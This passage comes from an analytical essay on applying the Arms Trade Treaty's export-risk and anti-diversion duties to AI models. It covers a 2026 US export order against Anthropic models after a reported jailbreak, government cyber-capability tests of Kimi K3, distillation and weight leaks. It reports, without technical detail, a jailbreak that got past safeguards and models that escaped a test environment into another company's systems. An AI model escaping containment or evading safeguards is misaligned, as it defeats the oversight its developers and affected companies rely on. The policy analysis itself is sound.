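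The ruling required the government to improve its assessment but not to reach a different decision. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019), the government had to reconsider existing licences but did not have to suspend them at once, which CAAT had not requested. According to CAAT, the trade secretary told Parliament in July 2020 that the new review had found any violations to be "isolated". This mattered because, under the EU guidance, isolated incidents do not necessarily reveal a buyer's attitude to the law and may not by themselves justify a refusal. The government resumed licensing, and the High Court dismissed CAAT's challenge to that decision in June 2023, according to the UK government's *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023).

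### British F-35 parts and Israel

In September 2024 the British government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The Foreign Secretary had advised that there was a clear risk of serious violations and that no other conclusion was open to him. But the government exempted F-35 parts unless it could identify them as going to Israel. British companies supply a shared pool of spare parts that Israel can draw from. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not cut off Israel alone, and that suspending its parts for every F-35 country would have a profound effect on international peace and security.

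Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the exception violated Articles 6 and 7 as well as the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention. It said Article 6 covered what a government should have known, and Article 7 prohibited an export if serious violations were more likely than not. The government relied on the narrow reading of "knowledge" and the literal reading of "overriding". It argued that disrupting the F-35 programme would have been immediately dangerous, but that Israel's use of a British part in a violation was uncertain.

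Males and Steyn did not decide which side had read the treaty correctly. Parliament has not made the Arms Trade Treaty part of domestic law, so an English court can normally interpret it only when it must do so to settle a question of domestic law. Al-Haq tried to raise such a question through the licensing criteria, in which the government promises to refuse any licence that would be inconsistent with the treaty. The judges held that the minister had deliberately set the criteria aside for F-35 parts, so his decision did not depend on them. They also held that a decision about taking part in a joint defence programme belongs to ministers, who answer to Parliament. If they had been able to consider the treaty, they would have asked only whether the government's reading was tenable, and they thought it was.

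The court did review the decision under domestic public law, which requires a good reason for departing from a published policy. Al-Haq objected that the government had examined the consequences of stopping exports in detail, but not how likely or serious the violations in Gaza might be. The judges confirmed that even the secret evidence contained no estimate of either beyond the general finding of a clear risk. They held that the minister could rationally conclude that such an estimate would not have changed his mind.

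This is in tension with the Yemen ruling, in which the failure to assess violations made the decision unlawful. The legal difference is that ministers applied their criteria in the earlier case and departed from them in the later one. In practice, a government can face less scrutiny when it sets its risk test aside than when it applies the test badly. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), largely because the minister had not claimed to apply the criteria.

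### Dutch F-35 parts and Israel

The Arms Trade Treaty carries more weight in Dutch courts because a decree on strategic goods prohibits licences that would conflict with the country's international obligations. This brings both the treaty and the EU Common Position into Dutch law.

After Israel's offensive in Gaza began in October 2023, the Dutch trade minister reviewed the general F-35 licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued. They lost in December 2023, but in February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the state to stop supplying Israel. The minister changed the licence accordingly, and the state appealed.

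On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) set aside the order, holding that the minister had no duty to reassess the licence when the facts changed. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025) explain in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* that the court relied on the wording of Article 7(7) and a matching clause in the Common Position, which merely encourage reassessment. The court's independent adviser had concluded that the two texts, together with the Geneva Conventions, imposed a duty to reassess. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025), the court should have given more weight to the purpose of the rules, as the European Court of Justice usually does, and might then have reached a partly different result.

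But the minister had chosen to reassess the licence, and the Supreme Court held that a government that does so must apply the mandatory criteria. If it finds a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, it must stop the exports, whatever its other interests. The court also held that the three organisations could rely on these rules on behalf of civilians in Gaza, because the rules exist partly to protect such people. It told the minister to make a new assessment within six weeks. It said judges could review the result but should not have made the assessment themselves. The ruling may perversely discourage reassessment, since a cautious minister can avoid the binding test by never reopening a licence.

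The exclusion of Israel stayed in force while the minister reconsidered. A ceasefire began a week after the judgment. On 14 November the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs told parliament in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025) that one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last. The government kept the exclusion and promised to reassess it again within six months.

The practical difference between Britain and the Netherlands was small. The Dutch exclusion covered parts sent directly to Israel, but not parts sent to other countries in the F-35 programme, which might reach Israel later. Males and Steyn observed that Dutch restrictions on these indirect exports appeared no tighter than the British ones.

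### Whether the duty changes exports

There is little evidence that Article 7 has prevented arms sales. Vestner examined all 58 public reports by states on how they were implementing the treaty, and studied the laws and policies of 20 states more closely. Only nine of the reports included actual or planned changes to national rules. Many of the other states, especially European exporters, had concluded that they already complied. The changes were mostly in states that previously had no specific controls on arms transfers. Vestner studied rules rather than individual licensing decisions, which are largely confidential, so his findings cannot show how many sales governments refused because of the treaty.

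The court cases do not show that the Arms Trade Treaty's own risk assessment stops exports. Britain suspended licences for Israel in 2024 after a risk assessment, but ministers applied the "clear risk" test, which came from the EU Common Position of 2008, six years before the treaty took effect. The Dutch courts did use the treaty, but the binding test in that case also came from the Common Position, and the treaty's own contribution, Article 7(7), helped the government.

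Critics see this as a fault in the treaty's design. Lustgarten, writing a few months after the treaty took effect, thought it was too early to judge its impact on the arms trade, but he found significant weaknesses and omissions. He argued that reformers should concentrate on how each country runs its licensing system, and cited Bromley and Brzoska, who found in 2008 that results varied significantly among EU members applying broadly similar criteria. The political scientist Anna Stavrianakis makes the more radical argument that the treaty helps legitimise the arms exports of liberal states, which can present a sale as responsible because it has been through a risk assessment. The Yemen case gives her argument some support, because the court found a serious flaw in the process, the government corrected it, and the exports resumed.

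The treaty's defenders regard it as a common minimum. It leaves states free to adopt stricter rules, and it gives governments that had no export criteria a set to start from. New Zealand wrote all the treaty's export criteria into its national law. The treaty also goes further than the EU rules in places, because it requires states to refuse an export when there is an overriding risk of terrorism or organised crime. It has influenced existing rules too. EU members added the clause on reassessment to their Common Position because of the treaty. Britain's 2014 criteria covered equipment that a buyer might use "in the commission of" a serious violation, while the 2021 version uses the treaty's phrase, "commit or facilitate".

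The defenders' case is strongest for countries that had few controls and weakest for the large exporters, whose decisions matter most. A common minimum also has to mean roughly the same thing everywhere, but Article 7 standardises what exporters must assess much more than what they decide. It lets one government refuse the rifles at a one-in-four risk, another approve them, and a third decide according to how much it values the buyer's border guard.

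## Risk assessment by states that supply AI

Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty suits sales that an official can examine one at a time, such as 2,000 rifles for one ministry. In June 2026 the United States for the first time required an export licence for access to an AI model, three days after the model went on sale to the public. The requirement lasted 18 days. The United States was applying its own export law, not the treaty, but the episode is the closest thing so far to an export assessment of a hosted model.

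### A voluntary review before release

An executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government a model before releasing it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the main American electronic intelligence agency, would use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry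 had pushed for 14.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. It also sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out in *Trump Administration issues Executive Order on AI and cybersecurity*. The review concerns what a model can do, regardless of who the customers are or where they live.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody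 had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the executive order.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told the administration that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. White House officials asked the NSA to investigate. The agency concluded that someone could strip the safeguards away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that at about 1 p.m. on Friday the government, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still up when a letter from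 the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The requirement covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

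### The dispute over the risk

Lutnick justified the letter by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The worry may have been more specific, since *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a third account. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly turned to export controls after he refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

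Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent them all. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear procedures. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

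Anthropic's later tests supported its description of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including one Chinese model and several older Anthropic models. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's reaction was out of proportion to the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

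Anthropic was measuring what this jailbreak had produced, and the tests show that it exposed little that was new. They do not fully answer the government's worry, because they cannot rule out that the next jailbreak would expose the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. The government seems to have been thinking about those abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

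### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

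Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

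Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

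That finding is hard to reconcile with the official explanation. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own risk evaluation. Pressed on whether his agency had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. The law firm HSF Kramer had already asked, in *License to model* (2026), how voluntary the review could be when export controls backed it.

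### The legal objections

BIS has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters, which privately notify one company that it now needs a licence, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the directive's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere, for models that had previously been under no export restriction.

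Lutnick relied on two powers, and critics questioned his use of both. The first is a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for turning a rule about named countries into a worldwide licence requirement. The second is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency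 and public notice process that the act requires. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that a letter like Lutnick's did not need one.

Both powers also apply only to exports, and it is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as one. One argument that it does is that foreign laboratories could copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because American rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release.

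No court has settled these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

### The June order measured against Article 7

Article 7 lists the harms that an exporter must consider, so anyone can ask whether a government considered them. Anthropic learned only that there was a risk of military intelligence use. The House members had to ask what standards and evidence the department had applied, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. A government can publish the harms it is worried about and the level of risk it will accept without publishing its test questions. There is a case for keeping those secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

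Article 7 also requires an exporter to be objective and not to discriminate. The June order did not discriminate among foreign customers, but only because nobody had examined any of them. A Canadian software company and a Russian intelligence service needed the same licence. Anthropic's supporters were more concerned about discrimination among suppliers. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order. The "bar that Mythos set" could have been a neutral reason for treating Anthropic differently, but outsiders could not check it without published test results for the other models.

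Before refusing an export, an exporter must consider measures that would reduce the risk. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to offer any, but on either account the discussion took less than a day. The eventual remedy, a new classifier and closer cooperation, took less than three weeks. Risks are easier to reduce with a hosted model than with rifles, because the provider can change the product for every customer at once, even after delivery. This is a good reason to give a developer a fixed period to repair a flaw, unless someone is already exploiting it.

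American officials held no consultation of the kind that Article 7 envisages with an importing state. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Britain, one of those countries, had useful evidence because its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. American officials could have asked what the institute found.

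The order also had a different purpose. The Commerce Department was protecting American national security, whereas most of the harms listed in Article 7 fall on people abroad. A model that helped a foreign police force track down dissidents might raise no concern under the American rule but still fail an Article 7 assessment.

Much of what went wrong in June was due to how the administration used its power. An agreement could require published criteria, written reasons, time to reply and consultation with the affected states. But any supplier state would have faced some of the difficulties, however fair its procedure. Anthropic could not tell who its foreign users were. The evidence was about the model and included very little about any recipient. The order worked only on an all-or-nothing basis, but it worked very quickly, and the last users lost access within five hours of the letter.

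### What a supplier state could assess

In the earlier example, a developer in State A sells hosted access to a bank in State B and licenses its model's weights to a cloud company there, which serves a customer in State C. If State A had a duty to assess AI exports, it would have to decide what counts as one export.

The June letter treated each user as a separate case. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the developer in State A had 100 million foreign users and an official spent ten minutes on each, the assessments would take more than 8,000 officials a full year, and ten minutes is too short to learn much about a user. State A could instead assess a class of customer, a model or a destination.

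| What State A assesses | Decision in the example | Workload | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | A licence for every employee of the bank who uses the model | Unmanageable for a mass service | Little in principle, but in practice officials could not look closely |
| A class of customer | Regulated banks in B may use the model, along with their staff | Moderate | Misuse inside an approved organisation, and the customers of an approved reseller |
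| A model | The model may go abroad, with certain safeguards | One assessment per release or major change | Differences between recipients |
| A destination | Customers in B may use the model; customers in C may not | Light | Users who hide where they are or go through another country |

The exemption of 26 June was an assessment by class of customer. Approving an organisation together with its foreign employees avoided sorting people by nationality, since the employer already knows who they are. This would work well for the bank but is harder for the cloud company, because approving the company also means approving customers State A has never heard of, including the one in C. Approval by class probably also favours large, established organisations, which are the easiest to vet.

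The executive order provides for assessment model by model, which keeps the number of cases manageable. China already requires a security assessment and a filing before any public-facing AI service is deployed there, and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 generative models had completed the process by the end of 2025. But State A would have to give the same answer for the bank and for a foreign intelligence service, so it would have to either refuse the bank something harmless or trust the safeguards to stop the intelligence service.

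Judging risk by destination is simpler still, and governments like this approach because it fits existing alliances. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a Trump administration programme to export packages of American AI to allies, with faster licence reviews for the companies it selects. The June order conflicted with that programme by treating allies and adversaries alike. But a list of countries is easy to evade. Anthropic was already withholding its models from adversary countries, but officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to them.

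A combination would probably work best. State A could test every advanced model and leave the weaker ones unrestricted. For the strongest, it could let the public in most countries use a version with heavy safeguards and reserve the less restricted version for vetted classes of customer. Anthropic did something close to this on its own with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no public authority checked the safeguards against a known standard and took responsibility for the result.

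### Testing a model and judging a customer

An official licensing a rifle export knows what the rifle can do and has to assess the ministry that wants it. With a new AI model, nobody knows exactly what it can do until someone tests it, and the official seldom knows much about who will use it.

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a task when a tester directs it to try. It might show that a model can break into six out of ten simulated networks, but not whether a bank in state B will ever ask it to. If the chance of a serious attempt is one in 10,000 at the bank and one in ten at a customer in state C, the risk from the customer is a thousand times greater, although the test result is the same for both.

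Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks has the same limit, because it does not assess the person using the jailbreak. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. These are sensible criteria for the technique, and they would have helped in June, when the two sides had no common measure of how bad the Amazon jailbreak was.

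For a mass service, the choice of unit can decide the outcome. Suppose again that 100 million people use the model, that one in a million makes a single attempt at a serious attack, and that the safeguards stop 99 attempts in every 100. The chance that any given user causes harm is one in 100 million, so an official assessing users would approve all of them. But there will be 100 attempts. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

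1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

On the Swiss reading of "overriding risk" (more likely than not), an official assessing the model as a whole would have to refuse it on the same evidence. An AI agreement would therefore have to define the unit of assessment before setting the risk threshold. For a mass service, estimating how much harm to expect (here, one successful attack) and how severe it would be would also make more sense than asking whether any harm will occur.

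Some risks arise before there is an export to assess. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had escaped and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators have concentrated on the terms of public release and paid too little attention to how companies contain the models they are running. An exporter's duty modelled on Article 7 would leave the same gap, since nobody had transferred anything in this case.

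### Open weights and the tests of Kimi K3

If the developer in State A publishes its model's weights, State A has no buyer to investigate and no destination to exclude. It can only assess the model, and it has to do so before publication. It cannot rely on the developer's safeguards, because people who run the weights themselves can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. At least one user will probably be both capable and hostile, so the assessment has to assume such a user.

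Tests of Kimi K3 show what a supplier state's risk assessment might look like, though China, the state that could have acted on the results, did not carry them out. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model jointly and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

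One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, scored 24%. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

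The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well below the leading American models but above GLM-5.2's 11.

Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which proves that it can, but the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders is better established, because the average number of steps and the ExploitBench results both show it. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in, and the testers gave the model its initial access. They concluded that Kimi K3 could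 attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to.

The finding about safeguards matters as much to an export assessment as the scores do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards.

The British and American governments had no authority over Moonshot. They were in the position of recipient states and could only warn their own companies. Under a duty like Article 7, China would have decided, and it could have used the two governments' test results, which came out four days before the deadline for publishing the weights. The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to run a fuller set once the weights were public, when no government could act on the results. TechInformed's *Open weight AI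 model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

Whether a conscientious official in Beijing should have allowed Kimi K3's publication is unclear. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 completed only six more steps on the simulated network and scored only eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. Publication looks tolerable if the official considers only that difference. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a government that assesses only the difference could approve a series of small increases that ends with a model it would never have approved all at once. A fixed ceiling, such as a rule against publishing any model that completes the simulated attack more than half the time, would prevent this. The official would then have to defend that ceiling against developers who could point to a rival's equally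 capable model in another country.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think that kind of competition defeats unilateral controls. They note that GLM-5.2 came out under a permissive licence the day after the June order, and that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so the order cannot have caused it, and price and quality are more likely reasons. Still, the growth means that a foreign customer refused by one supplier state can often find another supplier. Refusal is easiest to justify when the model is well ahead of every open alternative, as Mythos 5 was in June, but that justification lasts only as long as the lead.

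## Preventing diversion: duties on both sides of a transfer

An export assessment is a forecast about a particular buyer, so it is of little use if someone else ends up with the weapons. Officials who license the 2,000 rifles may judge the border guard correctly, but a quartermaster could still sell 200 of them, or the interior ministry could give the whole consignment to a militia abroad. Both are diversion under the Arms Trade Treaty, which does not define the word but refers in its preamble to the illicit market and to "unauthorized end use and end users".

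### What Articles 8 and 11 require

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires every state involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion, although people sometimes summarise the treaty as having exporters assess risk and importers prevent diversion. The article describes the exporter's role in the most detail. The exporting state must assess the risk that the export will be diverted and consider ways to reduce it, such as a programme agreed with the importer. It may also examine the companies involved, ask for more documents or assurances, or refuse the licence.

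Article 8 sets out the importing state's specific duties, which are light. The state must be able to give the exporter relevant information on request and to regulate arms imports "where necessary". Article 8 does not require it to guard an armoury or record serial numbers. Its general duty under Article 11 might cover both, but the treaty leaves the choice of measures to each government.

| | Exporting state | Importing state |
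|---|---|---|
| Risk of diversion | Must assess it for each export and consider ways to reduce it | Must take measures, which the treaty does not specify |
| Information | Must tell the importer about a licence on request, within its own laws and policies | Must be able to answer the exporter's questions |
| Control of the trade | Must authorise each export in advance | Must be able to regulate imports where necessary |
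| Records | Must keep them for at least ten years | Encouraged to keep them |
| A diversion it detects | Must take appropriate measures | Must take appropriate measures |

The duty to respond to a diversion applies only when a government detects one, so it can avoid the duty by not checking. The states involved in a transfer must also cooperate and exchange information to reduce the risk of diversion, but only "where appropriate and feasible".

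Article 11, on diversion, also leaves out ammunition and parts, since it applies only to the eight listed categories of weapons. Article 7 does cover ammunition, so an exporter must assess whether the buyer might misuse cartridges. The omission from Article 11 is odd because cartridges are easier to divert than rifles. They do not carry individual serial numbers, and an army is expected to use them up.

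### Certificates, assurances and inspections

The usual tool is the end-user certificate, which the interior ministry would sign for the rifles. The exporter can catch forgeries by asking its embassy to verify the signature, but the embassy cannot tell whether the official who signed was honest or whether the ministry will change its mind next year.

Exporters often add a re-export assurance, in which the buyer promises not to pass the weapons on without the exporter's written consent. If the buyer breaks that promise, the exporting government has a clear ground for complaint and a reason other customers will understand for refusing the next order, although the assurance cannot physically prevent the re-export.

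An exporter can find out whether the buyer has kept its promises only by checking after delivery. Inspectors visit the armoury and compare serial numbers with the delivery list. The exporter has to get the right to inspect before the sale, because a buyer that already has the rifles has little reason to admit inspectors. Vestner found that few governments make these checks.

Exporters can also share information. A broker whom one government turns away may apply to another, which will learn of the refusal only if the first government shares it. EU members notify each other when they refuse an arms licence. In 2020 the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty created the closed Diversion Information Exchange Forum, where they can discuss actual cases without publishing them.

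### Evidence from traced weapons

Investigators who trace recovered weapons have repeatedly found that the first delivery was lawful, or looked lawful, and that a government then passed the weapons on. In March 1999 Ukraine shipped 68 tons of arms to Burkina Faso, whose defence ministry had certified that the weapons were for its own use and that Burkina Faso was their final destination. A United Nations panel of experts on Sierra Leone reported in 2000 that, despite this certificate, most of the cargo went on within days to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo.

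In 2003 Switzerland sold hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which promised not to re-export them. Some of them turned up in Syria in 2012. Swiss investigators concluded that the Emirates had given part of the consignment to Jordan in 2004 and that the grenades had reached Syria from there. The breach went undiscovered for eight years, although an inspector visiting in 2005 could have found the shortfall by counting the remaining grenades. The Swiss government responded by making inspections after delivery a regular part of its export controls.

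The largest body of evidence comes from Conflict Armament Research, whose field teams record markings on weapons in war zones and ask the manufacturers and exporting governments where they sent them. For *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), it documented more than 40,000 items recovered from Islamic State forces in Iraq and Syria, nearly all of them ammunition. It found that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought weapons in eastern Europe and supplied them to Syrian opposition groups, breaking their assurances to the exporting states. Islamic State then obtained some of these weapons. One anti-tank missile went from a factory in the European Union to Islamic State fighters in Iraq in under two months.

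These cases cannot show how often diversion happens, because investigators start with weapons that have already been diverted and work mostly where a war has made them visible. In these cases, certificates and assurances showed afterwards that someone had broken a promise. Serial numbers and factory marks showed where it was broken, and it was usually outside investigators who read them, rather than the exporting or importing government. An importer's duty to prevent diversion would have done little in Burkina Faso or the Emirates, because in both cases the importing government itself passed the weapons on.

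### What counts as diversion for AI

An arms licence names an authorised user. Most AI exports need no licence, so usually only the provider's terms of service specify authorised users and uses. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by entities in China or other places where it does not offer its products. A competitor might sell to the same companies, in which case their use of Anthropic's model would be diversion but their use of the competitor's would not. States would have to decide which of these private restrictions they would enforce before they could promise to prevent diversion.

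Suppose they had done so in the earlier example of the developer in State A, the bank and the cloud company in State B, and the customer in State C. The developer does not want to serve that customer.

The customer could buy access from somebody who already has it. An employee of the bank might sell a login, or the cloud company might resell the service without checking who is buying. Resale is normal in cloud computing, so a third party's use of an account doesn't by itself prove diversion. The developer has to look for other signs, such as round-the-clock use of the bank's account when the bank closes at six. The nearest equivalent to a re-export assurance is a contract that requires the reseller to identify its customers. State B could strengthen that contract by registering resellers, much as Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that states register arms brokers.

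The customer could also set up a front company in B with a local address, director and bank account, which would pass most automated checks. The developer sees only what the company chooses to submit, but State B keeps the company register, can demand to know who owns the shares and can punish a false answer. A duty on the recipient state would probably help most against this form of AI diversion.

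Copying model weights is different, because the authorised user keeps the original. In February 2023 Meta gave access to the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The developer in A takes the same risk with the cloud company in B. An inspector could find the licensed copy in place even after a second copy had left the country.

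Inspection of weights therefore has to focus on security before delivery: who can reach the file, whether the system limits how much data can leave, and who would notice a leak. The developer can also put a slightly different hidden mark in each customer's copy. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy carried a watermark. Like a serial number, a mark may identify the source of a leak, but it doesn't prevent whoever has the weights from using them.

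The customer in C might want access only long enough to put millions of questions to the model and use the answers to train its own, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the figures do not measure how much the other companies' models gained.

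It is debatable whether distillation is diversion. The closest parallel in arms is a buyer who takes a rifle apart and manufactures copies. The original rifle never leaves the armoury, and Article 11 does not apply to the copies' design. Distillation also does not always break a rule, since developers routinely allow customers to train small models on their models' answers for some purposes. An agreement could treat distillation as a forbidden use and require providers to tell each other about suspicious accounts, but State B could contribute only if the accounts or the intermediaries were in its territory. State C, whose company gains a better model, would have little reason to help.

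### The American rule on rented chips

Remote compute access is the only route for which a government has tried to write a detailed rule against diversion. American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop them from renting the same chips in a third country, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to stop companies from getting round the sales restrictions this way, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

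A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and it applies wherever the data centre is. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

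American export rules define knowledge more broadly than the narrow reading of Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty. They count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a company cannot escape this standard by deliberately avoiding the facts. Under the new rule, chip exporters and data centres must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

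BIS drew the line at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

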